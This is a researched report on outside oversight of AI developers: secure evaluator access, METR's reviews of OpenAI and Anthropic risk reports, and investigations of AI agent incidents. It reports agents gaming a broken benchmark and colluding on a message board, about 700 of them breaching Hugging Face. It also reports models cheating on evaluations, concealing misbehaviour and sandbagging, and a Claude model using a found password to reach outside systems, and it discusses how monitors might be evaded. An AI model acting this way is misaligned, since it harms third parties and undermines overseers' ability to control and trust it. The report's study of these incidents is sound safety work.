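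Hurel and colleagues propose that developers keep weights in sealed environments that don't allow exports, log every session and make accounts expire automatically. Evaluators would undergo security screening and agree to destroy data afterwards. Charnock and colleagues add reading rooms for sensitive documents and a staff member to coordinate each evaluation, which should reduce the burden on engineers. Other industries already use many of these measures.

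A developer could also limit exposure by giving the auditor summaries of the model's activations, like those used in the lie-detection experiment, without handing over the weights. For each reply, the probe in that experiment received a hidden layer's activations averaged over the whole reply and compressed to 256 numbers, from 8,192 for Llama and Qwen. Such summaries would presumably be much less useful to a thief than the weights, although nobody seems to have measured how much they reveal. The auditor would also have to trust the developer to compute them from the right input, and the swapping experiment shows why that could be a problem.

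Privacy is a separate problem because training data and user logs may contain personal information. Charnock and colleagues suggest controlled querying, which lets an evaluator ask questions about a dataset without taking a copy. That should work for measuring what share of the data concerns dangerous biology. It suits an incident investigation less well, because the important detail may be in a single user's conversation.

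Some of the security controls could make an audit less effective. Hurel and colleagues suggest limiting an evaluator's connection to the agreed task, which would make it harder to investigate unexpected findings. They also want contracts to forbid bulk recording that someone could use to imitate a model. An auditor who needs 3,000 transcripts to train a lie detector would want an exception. If a developer reviews patterns in an evaluator's queries for signs of theft, it also learns what the evaluator is testing and can prepare the model for the next audit.

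Evaluators therefore have secrets to protect as well. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) argue in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation of proprietary AI systems* that both sides need protection. The developer would keep its weights private, and the evaluator its test questions. A secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer that neither side can look into while it runs, can do this. The developer loads the model, the evaluator loads the test, and only the result they agreed on comes out.

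Another option is a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that a particular model produced a particular answer from a particular input while keeping the weights secret. Such a proof would rule out the swapped answers in Goyal and colleagues' experiment without giving the auditor access to any hidden layers. Charnock and colleagues caution that these tools probably need to become more efficient before anyone can rely on them for very large models, and that enclaves still require everyone involved to be online at the same time. A proof also can't show that the model it covers is the one the company's staff are using, so an auditor would still have to check the company's servers or records.

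## Outside review of developers' risk reports: METR's work in 2025 and 2026

METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, is a non-profit that studies whether AI models could cause catastrophes by acting on their own. Between August 2025 and June 2026, it tested individual models before release, reviewed Anthropic's risk reports on its own models, and wrote its own risk report on four companies. All the companies took part voluntarily. METR took no payment for this work, according to its *Featured Research* page, though developers gave it access to models and usage credits.

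### What OpenAI told METR about GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, after METR and several other outside groups tested it. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reports that these groups received early versions of the model and selected results from OpenAI's own tests, and that some also received versions with fewer safeguards or direct access to the chain of thought. Beth Barnes, METR's chief executive, said in Transformer's *GPT-5 is no slowdown* that increased access and better methods had allowed METR to evaluate GPT-5 more meaningfully than earlier models.

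METR's main measurement is the time horizon, the length of task (in the time a skilled person would need) that a model completes in 50% of attempts. Some problems that could make this number misleading are hard to detect by testing. The model might underperform on purpose, which is called sandbagging. The developer might not disclose a tool that makes the model much more capable. Training might also have taught the model to keep incriminating reasoning out of its chain of thought, so that reading it would reveal little.

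METR therefore asked OpenAI a set of questions about such possibilities, which METR called an assurance checklist. OpenAI's answers on GPT-5 covered the model's expected capabilities, the pressures on it during training, how to get its best performance, and what its tools and permissions allowed it to do. According to Lucas Sato of METR, some details and the checklist's exact wording stayed private.

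In its November 2025 report on a later OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR summarised the company's answers to a similar checklist:

- OpenAI had not artificially suppressed relevant capabilities, and training had put no direct pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning.
- The capabilities METR measured fitted the trend OpenAI expected from the growth in training, and there was no particular reason to think the model's reasoning was harder to monitor than METR would assume.
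- OpenAI knew of no evidence that directly contradicted METR's main results, and had shared any technique or tool known to improve performance drastically.
- OpenAI did not rely on the model for critical safety work, and did not let it perform security-critical functions without some human oversight.

OpenAI also gave METR confidential information about how fast its models might improve. METR says that it did not independently verify any of these answers and assumed they were true.

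METR could check a few of OpenAI's assurances indirectly. The new model's time horizon was about 2 hours 42 minutes, compared with 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5, which fits the claim that its capabilities were on trend. METR also had an AI monitor search 51 transcripts for signs of sandbagging. The monitor flagged seven, and human reviewers judged all seven to be false alarms. The monitor had caught 79% of artificial examples of sandbagging. This figure is a rare published estimate of something like the detection probability *d*, but it applies only if a sandbagging model writes down what it is doing. That assumption is supported by OpenAI's assurance about training pressure, which METR had no way to test.

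An unverified answer can still be evidence. As an invented example, suppose there is a 10% chance that a developer has a hidden problem, and a developer without the problem always gives a reassuring answer. If developers with the problem also give that answer 30% of the time, out of dishonesty or ignorance, hearing it lowers the chance of a problem to about 3% (0.03 ÷ 0.93). If they give it 90% of the time, the chance only falls to about 9%. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) states that OpenAI's answers on GPT-5 made METR more confident that its results weren't misleading, so METR apparently thought a false answer was fairly unlikely.

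Specific questions probably help with this. A company that leaves something out of a report can call it an oversight, but an employee might recognise a wrong answer to a direct question and object to it. When METR later sent Anthropic a checklist, it asked the company to let its staff read the answers. But keeping the answers confidential from everyone else leaves fewer people able to notice a false one.

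METR also had little time. It sent the November checklist a day after it first got access to the model, received the most important answers five days later, and gave OpenAI a draft report four days after that. Two days before receiving the draft, OpenAI warned METR that a bug might have affected the version it was testing and said METR should ideally repeat its evaluations.

### Testing Anthropic's argument about sabotage

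METR's review of Anthropic started from the company's own written argument. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that there was a very low but not fully negligible risk that misaligned actions by Anthropic's models, meaning actions their developers didn't intend, would contribute substantially to a catastrophe. Anthropic published the report in October 2025 together with an internal review and METR's review.

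METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes the access Anthropic gave METR over about two months. The METR team read the unredacted report, a draft of the internal review, sample data from earlier tests of the models' alignment, and the evidence behind an internal decision that Claude Opus 4 was below a capability threshold. The team could question Anthropic staff in a shared chat channel. Anthropic also let the team talk to Apollo Research, which had tested an early version of the model.

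The report covered nine routes to sabotage, such as a model poisoning its successors' training data, and made three general claims about why Opus 4 was unlikely to succeed. For each claim, METR asked whether the evidence was clear and reasonably complete, whether the reasoning supported the claim, and whether METR agreed with it overall. METR could therefore accept a conclusion while rejecting an argument for it. For example, Anthropic cited how easily users could trick Opus 4 with malicious instructions as a sign of its limited abilities, but METR considered this evidence barely relevant. METR was also unconvinced that success in auditing games, including the one with the hidden objective described earlier, meant that Anthropic would catch subtle misalignment, because the planted flaws were broad and easy to trigger.

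A more serious disagreement was over the claim that Opus 4 couldn't reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR replied that a model might not need to put a misaligned goal into words, especially if training had penalised it for doing so. Anthropic had answered on the checklist that there was negligible training pressure on the chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report.

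This is perhaps the best example in METR's work of a review producing information missing from the self-report. The company's first answer seems to have been an honest mistake, and it shows how unreliable a checklist answer can be when the company hasn't looked closely.

METR tried to check the other answers by interviewing employees who hadn't seen them, which resembles a backcheck. Anthropic put out an open call for volunteers and let METR contact staff privately. METR interviewed only one person and noticed no substantial inconsistencies. It can't learn much about a company from one interview, particularly if volunteers are more comfortable with their employer than other employees are.

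METR also couldn't directly verify Anthropic's estimates of the increase in effective computing power from earlier models to Opus 4. These estimates mattered because the safety argument relied partly on Opus 4 not being dramatically more capable than models people already knew well.

An earlier draft of METR's review listed six significant and 17 minor issues, and the final version listed three significant and nine minor ones. Some of the issues in the final version were new, so more than 11 of the original 23 no longer appeared. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was very low, partly because Opus 4's capabilities were limited.

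METR repeated the exercise in early 2026 for a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. It asked more than two dozen questions, and its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) includes some of what it learned from the answers. Anthropic had automatically scanned its training tasks for any that reward a model for seeking power, but the scan had failed to run on 4% of the tasks. Staff had done a basic check of those by hand, which reassured METR. Anthropic also disclosed methodological problems in a test of covert sabotage, which meant that Opus 4.6 was probably worse at covert sabotage than reported. METR became slightly less worried about the model but slightly more worried about undiscovered problems in Anthropic's other experiments.

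METR also had evidence from its own measurements of time horizons. It had found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with five for its predecessor, though the two sets of tests were not strictly comparable. It doubted that Anthropic's alignment tests would catch everything, since a model may recognise a test, and it thought the evidence for an upper limit on the model's abilities was weak. It still agreed that the sabotage risk was "very low but not negligible". It was more confident in this conclusion because the public had already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident.

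Anthropic then revised the report, and METR reviewed the new version separately. The second review dropped two significant and six minor issues, and METR moved from "mostly agree" to "agree" on the claim that Anthropic's training was relatively unlikely to produce dangerous goals. METR's two main objections remained. METR (2026) published both reviews, so readers can see roughly what the review process changed, and recommended the review of the original version.

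METR questioned why the new model was more willing than earlier ones to help with AI safety research. Anthropic explained the cause in private and METR dropped the issue, but METR's review doesn't include the explanation, so readers can't follow that part of the review.

### Judging the redactions

Unlike someone who sees only the redacted report, a reviewer who has read both versions can tell whether a blacked-out passage hides a trade secret or bad news. In the 2025 review, Anthropic asked METR to comment publicly on its redactions. METR considered how much Anthropic had removed and of what kind, whether the stated reasons were justified, whether the redactions reasonably balanced the company's interests with the public's, and whether any of the removed text affected METR's disagreements with the report.

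The 2025 redactions were small and mostly covered how Anthropic filters data and trains its models. METR thought they were reasonable on balance. It asked Anthropic to summarise the removed details about differences between models, because METR's conclusions partly depended on them. The public version then included the fact that METR had received an estimate of the growth in effective computing power, but not the estimate itself.

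The report on Opus 4.6 had five redactions. Anthropic labelled four as protecting intellectual property. METR found that one of these four contained no intellectual property but was commercially sensitive, which Anthropic had also stated. Anthropic labelled the fifth "public safety reasons", and METR thought the label should also have mentioned operational security. METR accepted all five redactions but thought Anthropic could have published some of the information in one of them with little downside.

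These corrections are small, but they suggest that METR compared the labels with the text underneath. But METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave out information that it shared only in correspondence. A company could therefore get a favourable statement on its redactions by keeping awkward material out of the draft.

### A survey of 16 employees

The next review was less favourable. In a section of its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that the risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that the section did not adequately support this conclusion.

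The section relied mainly on a survey of 16 Anthropic employees, because Opus 4.6 did too well on most of the company's autonomy tests for them to be informative. The crucial question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools and the software around it. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Employees who thought the chance was 45% and those who thought it was 0.1% would have given the same answer, so even a unanimous result could not show that the chance was very low.

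Five of the 16 participants had initially given higher answers. Three thought a replacement was likely, and two thought it was already possible. Anthropic contacted those five to clarify their answers, then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR learned from correspondence that one of them had never directly answered the question. In fact, 15 participants answered below 50%, some of them only after a follow-up, and one gave no direct answer.

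Follow-ups can correct real misunderstandings, but Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk, so nobody would have found out if some of the other 11 had also misread the question. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone, although METR saw only summaries of the conversations. The survey's wording may also have influenced answers, since it described the task as listing capabilities that "we don't expect to see" in the next three months.

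METR had another reason to distrust such surveys. In its own randomised trial in 2025, experienced software developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI tools, but thought the tools had made them faster.

Two other objections concerned the section's logic. Anthropic treated AI research as an early indicator for research in other fields, including dangerous ones, without giving an explicit argument. It also considered only full automation, though progress could still speed up dramatically if AI did all the engineering and experiments while people chose the direction.

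METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own evaluations and on months of public use of Opus 4.6 without credible reports of the model automating any risky field of science. METR (2026) wrote in its May summary that it would probably have disagreed based on the original report alone. The later evidence was good, but it was not available to anyone deciding in February whether to release the model.

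METR agreed with Anthropic in both reviews, and the survey was a weakness in both cases. But the sabotage report had other support, including alignment tests, monitoring and security measures. The section on automated research relied much more on the survey, so the survey's flaws weakened that section more.

In its updated review, METR expected Anthropic to make only two changes on this point. The company would make clear that one employee had never answered the question directly, and it would add the word "modest" to its description of the improvements. Because it expected these changes, METR removed one significant and one minor issue. Resolving the other objections would require a better survey or different evidence. For the survey, METR suggested more participants, neutral wording and an option such as "<1% chance".

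### A report on four companies

In each of the Anthropic reviews, the company chose the risks, the main claims and most of the evidence. Reviewers can find weak and sometimes missing steps in the company's argument. For example, METR noticed that the Opus 4.6 report no longer listed the 2025 version's assumption that no other major AI developer used Claude models at scale. But a reviewer who starts from the company's document is less likely to think of a danger the company never considered. A third party that builds its own case has to decide what could go wrong and what evidence would settle the question, which takes more work and more kinds of access.

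METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot covering Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR examined whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, and answered questions about how it used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, then wrote the public report after the companies approved which of their non-public information it could disclose.

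This arrangement covered models that the public couldn't use, and METR intended to repeat it periodically, not just when a company released something. That partly addresses the problem Kwon and Casper raised about internal models. A reviewer who sees four companies at once might also notice when one company's answer is unusual.

METR organised the evidence into means, motive and opportunity. To assess means, it ran four benchmarks of its own, used two others, and gave the agents eight open-ended challenges. To assess motive, it looked at cheating by agents in its own tests, public reports, and incidents that the companies described to it privately. To assess opportunity, it looked at whether the companies' monitoring would catch harmful actions, and drew on a linked exercise in which a METR researcher tested some of Anthropic's monitoring from inside the company.

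METR's *Progress Report March-June 2026* (2026) relied on both testing and trust in the companies. METR concluded from information about the models' design that each company's most capable model could not reason through many sequential steps without writing them in its chain of thought. It also measured how well models performed on four benchmarks without a written chain of thought. But it relied on the companies' statements that they had not intentionally trained the reasoning to look legible. As with OpenAI's earlier assurances, if one of those statements was wrong, the chain of thought might be a poorer guide to what the model was doing than it appeared.

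METR concluded that the companies' internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not the means to make them highly robust.

METR was open about the weaknesses of the process. Any company could leave silently before approving the use of its information, so readers can't tell a company that dropped out from one that never took part. The company with the worst private report would have had the most reason to leave. In Gujarat, the regulator could at least see which plants had filed no audit.

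The companies could also redact or anonymise non-public information about themselves. METR mentioned redactions in the report only if it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it acknowledged that some interesting supporting details had been removed without a note. METR stated that nothing else important had been removed, but it was judging importance to its own conclusions, and a reader with a different question might have wanted those details.

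METR writes that its work depends on good relationships with the companies, and that this affected its decisions. It had a relatively high bar for contesting redactions and avoided inviting comparisons between companies. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant to the assessment. Leaving out weak claims is normal editorial practice, but the worry is that METR had no similar reason to leave out weak claims that flattered a company, so the public report may be somewhat more favorable to the companies than the evidence was. METR stands by its conclusions and thinks future assessments need clearer standards for what companies must disclose.

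### Who could stop publication

The four companies in the pilot had no right to approve the public report. METR sent them a draft a week before publication to give them notice, and made minor edits in response to their comments. In METR's next project with OpenAI, the June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's communications and legal teams again had to approve the text (METR, 2026).

| METR's publication | The company's power over it | Changes, by METR's account |
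|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, August 2025 | Review before publication | Checklist details, longer reasoning extracts and some context removed; no effect on conclusions |
| Anthropic's pilot sabotage report, October 2025 | Review before publication | None |
| Sabotage report on Opus 4.6, March 2026 | Redaction and a general veto | One minor issue reworded |
| Automated research section, May 2026 | Redaction and a general veto | None |
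| Frontier Risk Report, May 2026 | No veto; companies controlled their own non-public information | Some supporting details removed, minor edits |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | Approval required | No effect on conclusions |

METR had an informal understanding with both OpenAI and Anthropic that the companies would review its reports to protect confidential information, not to approve its conclusions about risk. METR's published reports are consistent with that, but any report that a company had blocked would not be among them. Anthropic reduced this problem in 2026 by letting METR say publicly, throughout the process, that it was conducting a review, so people could have asked where the review was if Anthropic had vetoed its publication.

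OpenAI's sample contract terms are stricter about unreleased models. They treat outputs as confidential if they come from a model that OpenAI has not released to the general public by the assessor's planned publication date. An assessor under these terms would need written permission to publish findings about a model that OpenAI kept for internal use, whereas METR can freely publish findings that depend only on public information. METR warns readers not to treat its OpenAI evaluations as robust formal oversight.

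The GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation also showed why access to a model may not be enough. METR detected cheating at a higher rate than for any public model it had tested in the same setup. It estimated the model's time horizon at about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours if cheating counted as success, so it treated neither number as robust. OpenAI had also shared updated answers to METR's questions and information about internal incidents, some of which involved the model concealing misbehaviour.

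METR found this somewhat reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI's monitoring would also catch more dangerous tendencies. METR added that a future model with far fewer visible problems might be more worrying, since it could have learned to evade the monitoring. An evaluator would need deep access to the company's internal systems to tell such a model from one whose behavior had actually improved.

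## Outside investigations of AI agent incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic

METR's reviews of risk reports dealt mostly with what a model might do, but after an incident outsiders can study what models did, if the company kept good records and shares them. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each agreed to let METR investigate cases in which their agents had broken into other organisations' systems. The two agreements differed a lot in time and scope.

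The OpenAI case began on 8 July, when agents the company was testing on a hacking benchmark called ExploitGym started exchanging messages, although OpenAI meant each to work alone. Faults in the benchmark had made many agents' tasks impossible, and they searched together for a way to get a passing score anyway. They reached the internet, found exposed login credentials for Hugging Face there, and broke into parts of its production systems between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, linked it to the break-in the next day and disclosed it on 21 July.

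### Six days at OpenAI

On 29 July, OpenAI agreed to an investigation by Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. They started work on OpenAI's premises that evening. They planned to stay for two days but spent six days there over three visits. Their report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), came out on 26 August.

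The researchers and OpenAI agreed on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and in what order, how their reasoning developed, whether they tried to conceal their actions, how they worked together, and whether the benchmark had contributed to their behaviour. OpenAI asked for the last question. The agreement omitted three topics from a list METR had published of what such an investigation could cover: whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. It also left out the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes.

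OpenAI set the period under investigation as 26 June to 13 July, but nearly all the transcripts the researchers received dated from 7 July or later. The researchers could not search OpenAI's systems themselves and had to ask staff for datasets. They talked to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. METR again took no fee but accepted usage credits, which it estimated were worth about $400,000.

An internal research model accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack, and METR couldn't run it. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident, and said that its own researchers couldn't use it either. That was probably a sensible precaution, but it ruled out experiments like the one on o3, in which researchers edited the model's reasoning to see whether it would act differently. METR could read the reasons the agents had written down, but couldn't test whether those reasons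 explained the agents' actions.

The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions. OpenAI said it could not reconstruct them with the time and computing power available, so the investigators estimated them. They found moments when an agent had learned the real time, for example by running a command that displays the date, and spread the other actions evenly between those moments. To test this method, they hid known times and estimated each one from its neighbours. Half of the errors were under about 12 seconds, but the largest was about nine hours. The test somewhat overstates the method's accuracy because known times tend to cluster together, and the estimates are weakest near the start and end of a transcript. They are therefore too imprecise to give an exact order of events across a thousand agents, though the order of the main stages should be reliable.

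### How the missing transcripts arrived

On their first visit, the researchers began with about 80 transcripts and 150,000 entries from the main message board the agents had used. When they asked for more, OpenAI added about 200 transcripts and, late on the last day, the complete collection of 1.2 million entries. Most of the entries were fragments of files, and the researchers later pieced them together into more than 70,000 messages and files. In the draft they submitted on 1 August, the researchers wrote that they could not draw confident conclusions.

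One problem was that OpenAI staff had chosen the transcripts by searching for signs of particular steps in the intrusion. That is a reasonable way to find out how a break-in happened, but it yields mostly transcripts of agents that took part, so they can't show what share of agents joined the attack or what the others were doing.

On 3 August the researchers told OpenAI that it could supply a broader set of data, or they could go ahead with what they had and describe clearly what might be missing. OpenAI chose the second option, saying that the broader set would take substantially longer to assemble. It also invited the researchers back for two days to clarify how it had assembled the existing data.

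During that second visit, on 5 and 6 August, the researchers tested how much of the activity their transcripts covered. They drew 100 messages at random from the board, found that 15 concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and searched their transcripts for the agents that had written those 15, but found only three. Their next draft warned that they could be missing important events. OpenAI then repeated the test on about 300 messages about the attack and traced 25% of them. Allowing for some misses, it put the true share at roughly 30%. It also searched harder for the original 15 and found six. The researchers' search had therefore missed half of what could be found, but they were right that they had transcripts for only a minority of the activity.

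OpenAI invited the researchers back again and provided 1,196 transcripts on 15 and 16 August. This time the rule was to include every ExploitGym run between 7 and 13 July that had touched the main message board. With the earlier transcripts, some of which were duplicates, the researchers now had about 1,300. They repeated their test with a new random sample of 100 messages and could link 99 of them to an agent in the set. If those agents had written only 95% of the messages, the chance of linking at least 99 would have been about 4%. However, many transcripts lacked a small part of an agent's activity, so METR estimated that it had a bit over 90% of what the agents did on the board.

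The fuller set changed the report substantially. All the graphs and most of the analysis come from the last visit. The researchers could now match most messages to the agents that wrote and read them. This let them follow the large joint projects from which the attack grew, and estimate that about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 of those had joined the attack. They also corrected a basic misunderstanding. They had assumed that a name they kept seeing on the board referred to a phase of some project, but it was the name of an agent that handed out work to others.

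They also learned on this visit that about 7% of the transcripts contained entries that did not match what the agent had done. All the mismatches they found were small and obvious, but they could not rule out others that were harder to spot.

If the investigation had ended after two days as planned, the public would have received a report based on a selected minority of the evidence. METR credits OpenAI's willingness to share more, and the draft's warnings probably helped too. OpenAI was about to publish its own account, and an outside report saying that the researchers had seen less than a third of the relevant activity would have been awkward for the company. The researchers could describe that gap convincingly because they had measured it. But part of the delay may have been unavoidable, since OpenAI was still working out what had happened and may not have been able to produce the fuller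 set of evidence in July.

### AI models as investigators

Three people could not have read all this material. Most of the transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Even if the average were only two million tokens, or about 1.5 million words, someone reading 250 words a minute would need 100 hours for each transcript. Reading all of them would take 130,000 hours, or around 65 years of full-time work.

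The researchers therefore delegated most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. The agents searched every transcript for twelve kinds of behaviour, rated the examples, and wrote up what they found. The output ran to well over a thousand pages, and the researchers had no time to read much of the analysis from at least two of the twelve searches. Limits on how fast they could use the model slowed the work at first. OpenAI raised the limit from 40 million tokens a minute to 180 million on the second visit and 400 million on the third. It also turned off filters that had been blocking work on hacking material.

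The analysis agents made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time. One agent left a large amount of data out of a figure. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. METR thinks a competent person with enough time would have avoided most such errors.

Bias is harder to correct than random error, because further checks by the same model may repeat the bias. The investigators found that Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, its summary did not make clear that an agent's action was plainly malicious and deceptive. When the researchers had a second Sol agent review the case, it suggested that the first might have made the behaviour sound *more* worrying than it was.

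Sol was also one of the models under investigation, accounting for about 5% of the agents in the attack. METR could not rule out that the analysis agents lied or deliberately misled the researchers. The researchers noticed no case of this but were not confident they would have noticed one.

These weaknesses affect some findings more than others. The message board's existence is certain, because the researchers had the messages and read many of them. The figure of 700 attackers depends on Sol's classification of transcripts, though people spot-checked it and the message traffic also points to a large group of attackers. The findings about what agents rarely did are the least secure. For example, Sol found between three and six real cases of an agent considering whether to alert a human, and none in which an agent tried to. It also found little reasoning about hiding from people. If Sol interpreted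 the transcripts too charitably, it would tend to underestimate concealment. OpenAI researchers said that separate monitoring for severe deception had found nothing notable so far. That is some reassurance, but this monitoring was also OpenAI's and was unfinished.

The search for unreliable records identified 96 transcripts but missed several cases the researchers had found in other ways. A future investigation could plant examples to measure how many cases its searches miss, as METR had done for its sandbagging monitor. It could also search with another developer's model, which would be less likely to have the same blind spots. OpenAI might well refuse, because a competitor's model would have to read its models' raw chains of thought.

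METR still thinks using AI was worthwhile, since nobody could have done a similar investigation in the time available without it. That seems right, because the practical alternative to an imperfect reading of nearly all the transcripts was a careful human reading of very few.

### Two reports on the same day

OpenAI also published its technical report on 26 August. METR had not seen it beforehand, and the agreement did not cover checking its claims. OpenAI had used METR's work to inform its own analysis, so where the two reports agree, the confirmation is weaker than if two teams had worked separately from separate evidence.

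The two accounts agree on the main course of events. Both attribute most of the activity to the internal research model and a smaller part to GPT-5.6 Sol, and both describe agents sharing information on a message board that OpenAI had never intended. METR gave a much clearer picture of how many agents were involved. According to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), people had previously believed that one or two agents were responsible.

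OpenAI and METR give somewhat different accounts of the agents' motives. In OpenAI's account, agents inferred that Hugging Face might hold models, datasets and solutions relevant to their tasks. METR concluded that the main aim was to learn how the benchmark's automatic scorer worked, not to steal answers. Of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, Sol classified about 60% as primarily interested in the scorer and about 30% in solutions or other agents' records. These percentages are uncertain because METR's researchers had no time to check the classifications carefully and thought the two motives were often hard to separate. The difference matters for preventing a repeat, because keeping answers off the internet would remove the temptation for an agent that wants a solution but wouldn't do much about one looking for a general way to fool the grading.

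METR also reported that agents often wrote in their chains of thought that the attack was outside their task, and sometimes that it was unethical, but rarely stopped because of this. It found that the benchmark had contributed too. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its targets can't be exploited in the intended way, and agents given impossible tasks had a strong incentive to look for a way to cheat.

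OpenAI's report is the better source on the company's own conduct. It describes agents leaving each other notes during training in May, and an internal team that saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access around 26 May. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run, and the people on call advised that the run didn't need to be stopped. On 5 July responders found that agents had gained administrator access to an internal system. OpenAI took that system offline, applied fixes and resumed its hacking evaluations on 7 July, a day before the events that led to the Hugging Face attack. The leaders responsible for incident response had not understood the importance of the message board.

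OpenAI itself disclosed the missed warnings that Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) put in its headline. They were perhaps the most embarrassing facts about the company, and the outside investigators had agreed not to examine them. The alerts of 27 June and 5 July fell within the investigation's dates, but none of its seven questions covered how OpenAI had handled them. OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing this, but readers have only its word for who knew what and whether there were other warnings.

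METR did not test two of OpenAI's reassurances, which CyberScoop quotes. The first is that models are over 100 times less inclined to compromise infrastructure under the settings used in ChatGPT. The second is that a review system OpenAI uses in its products would have flagged many of the agents' dangerous actions. METR thought OpenAI's filters for hacking requests would probably have blocked many of the actions if they had been on, but it had not investigated this. OpenAI did hire CrowdStrike, a security company, to validate key findings.

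### How independent the investigation was

David Krueger's complaint that outside groups depend on OpenAI's goodwill applies here. The questions required OpenAI's agreement, and OpenAI chose the dates, decided what data to provide and could redact any non-public information. It also commented on drafts, and the researchers responded by making corrections and changing the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. Forlini (2026) wrote in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI still had not disclosed some things even with both reports out. CyberScoop reported that fifteen state attorneys general had written to OpenAI in August asking for details of the incident, and that Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena.

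The researchers stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what the text noted. They had secured the right to describe the scope and terms of their work, and they marked redactions where they occurred. OpenAI said it had not redacted any of the transcripts it gave them, and they saw no sign that it had. OpenAI also invited the researchers back twice to find more, which suggests that it did not want a whitewash.

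As with METR's report on four companies, the statement about redactions covers only what mattered to the authors' own conclusions. Those conclusions did not address OpenAI's safeguards, its response to earlier alerts, or why the main model behaved as it did. The redactions they did note included how OpenAI had trained and used that model, which would interest a reader trying to understand its behavior.

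Readers can also only partly check the researchers' interpretation. The researchers' private report to OpenAI contained more than 100 raw extracts from chains of thought, but OpenAI limited the public version to 30 to protect its intellectual property. The researchers paraphrased some of the others and marked several of those paraphrases as uncertain. Readers can't compare the paraphrases with the original text.

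The investigators knew that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate serious incidents in future, and they wrote that such considerations "impacted judgment calls we made" in drafting, editing and negotiating redactions. They stand by their substantive claims. METR had described a similar pressure in its report on four companies, but that pressure is arguably stronger after an incident, because a company in trouble has more to lose from letting investigators in.

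It is hard to tell how much the concern about future access changed the report, because nobody outside can compare the drafts. The published text includes findings unflattering to OpenAI, including the number of agents and their disregard for the limits of their task. The concern could still have influenced smaller matters, such as which examples to include or how strongly to word a criticism. Investigators with a legal right of entry would worry less about being invited back, but they would still depend on staff who were willing to explain the data.

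The narrow scope can also be defended on practical grounds. Three researchers barely got through their seven questions in six days. Investigating the security breach and the company's decisions too would have required different expertise and probably weeks more. This is a reason for a second investigation, which the state authorities may yet carry out.

### The incident Anthropic's first scan missed

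The Hugging Face attack prompted Anthropic to search its own records. On 30 July Anthropic reported that it had reviewed 141,006 runs of hacking evaluations and found three incidents, involving six runs, in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a mistake in the test setup had left them connected.

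The review was incomplete because Anthropic had relied on an AI agent to find the runs that might have had internet access, and the agent missed a batch of transcripts. Staff noticed the batch in August while preparing material for METR. They scanned it and found a fourth incident, which Anthropic disclosed on 9 September.

This incident occurred in January 2026 and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. According to SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’*, the model accidentally broke the machine it was supposed to attack, which made its task impossible. It tried and failed to end the task eight times. It then found an outside organisation's machine, gained administrator access with a password it discovered there, and viewed one person's personal information. The model considered that the machine might belong to someone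 unconnected with the exercise in only 1% of its reasoning passages. Anthropic was less concerned about this case than about the other three, partly because the model had tried to stop, but its assessment was only preliminary.

Anthropic's staff, not METR, found the fourth incident, because they had to assemble records for an outside investigator. An outside investigation can therefore be useful before it begins, since a company preparing data for outsiders has to explain where the data came from and may discover that something is missing. Anthropic might have noticed the batch eventually anyway, but it had already published its findings as the result of a large review.

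Anthropic then ran a much wider search. It scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million (about 2%) that the scan flagged. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

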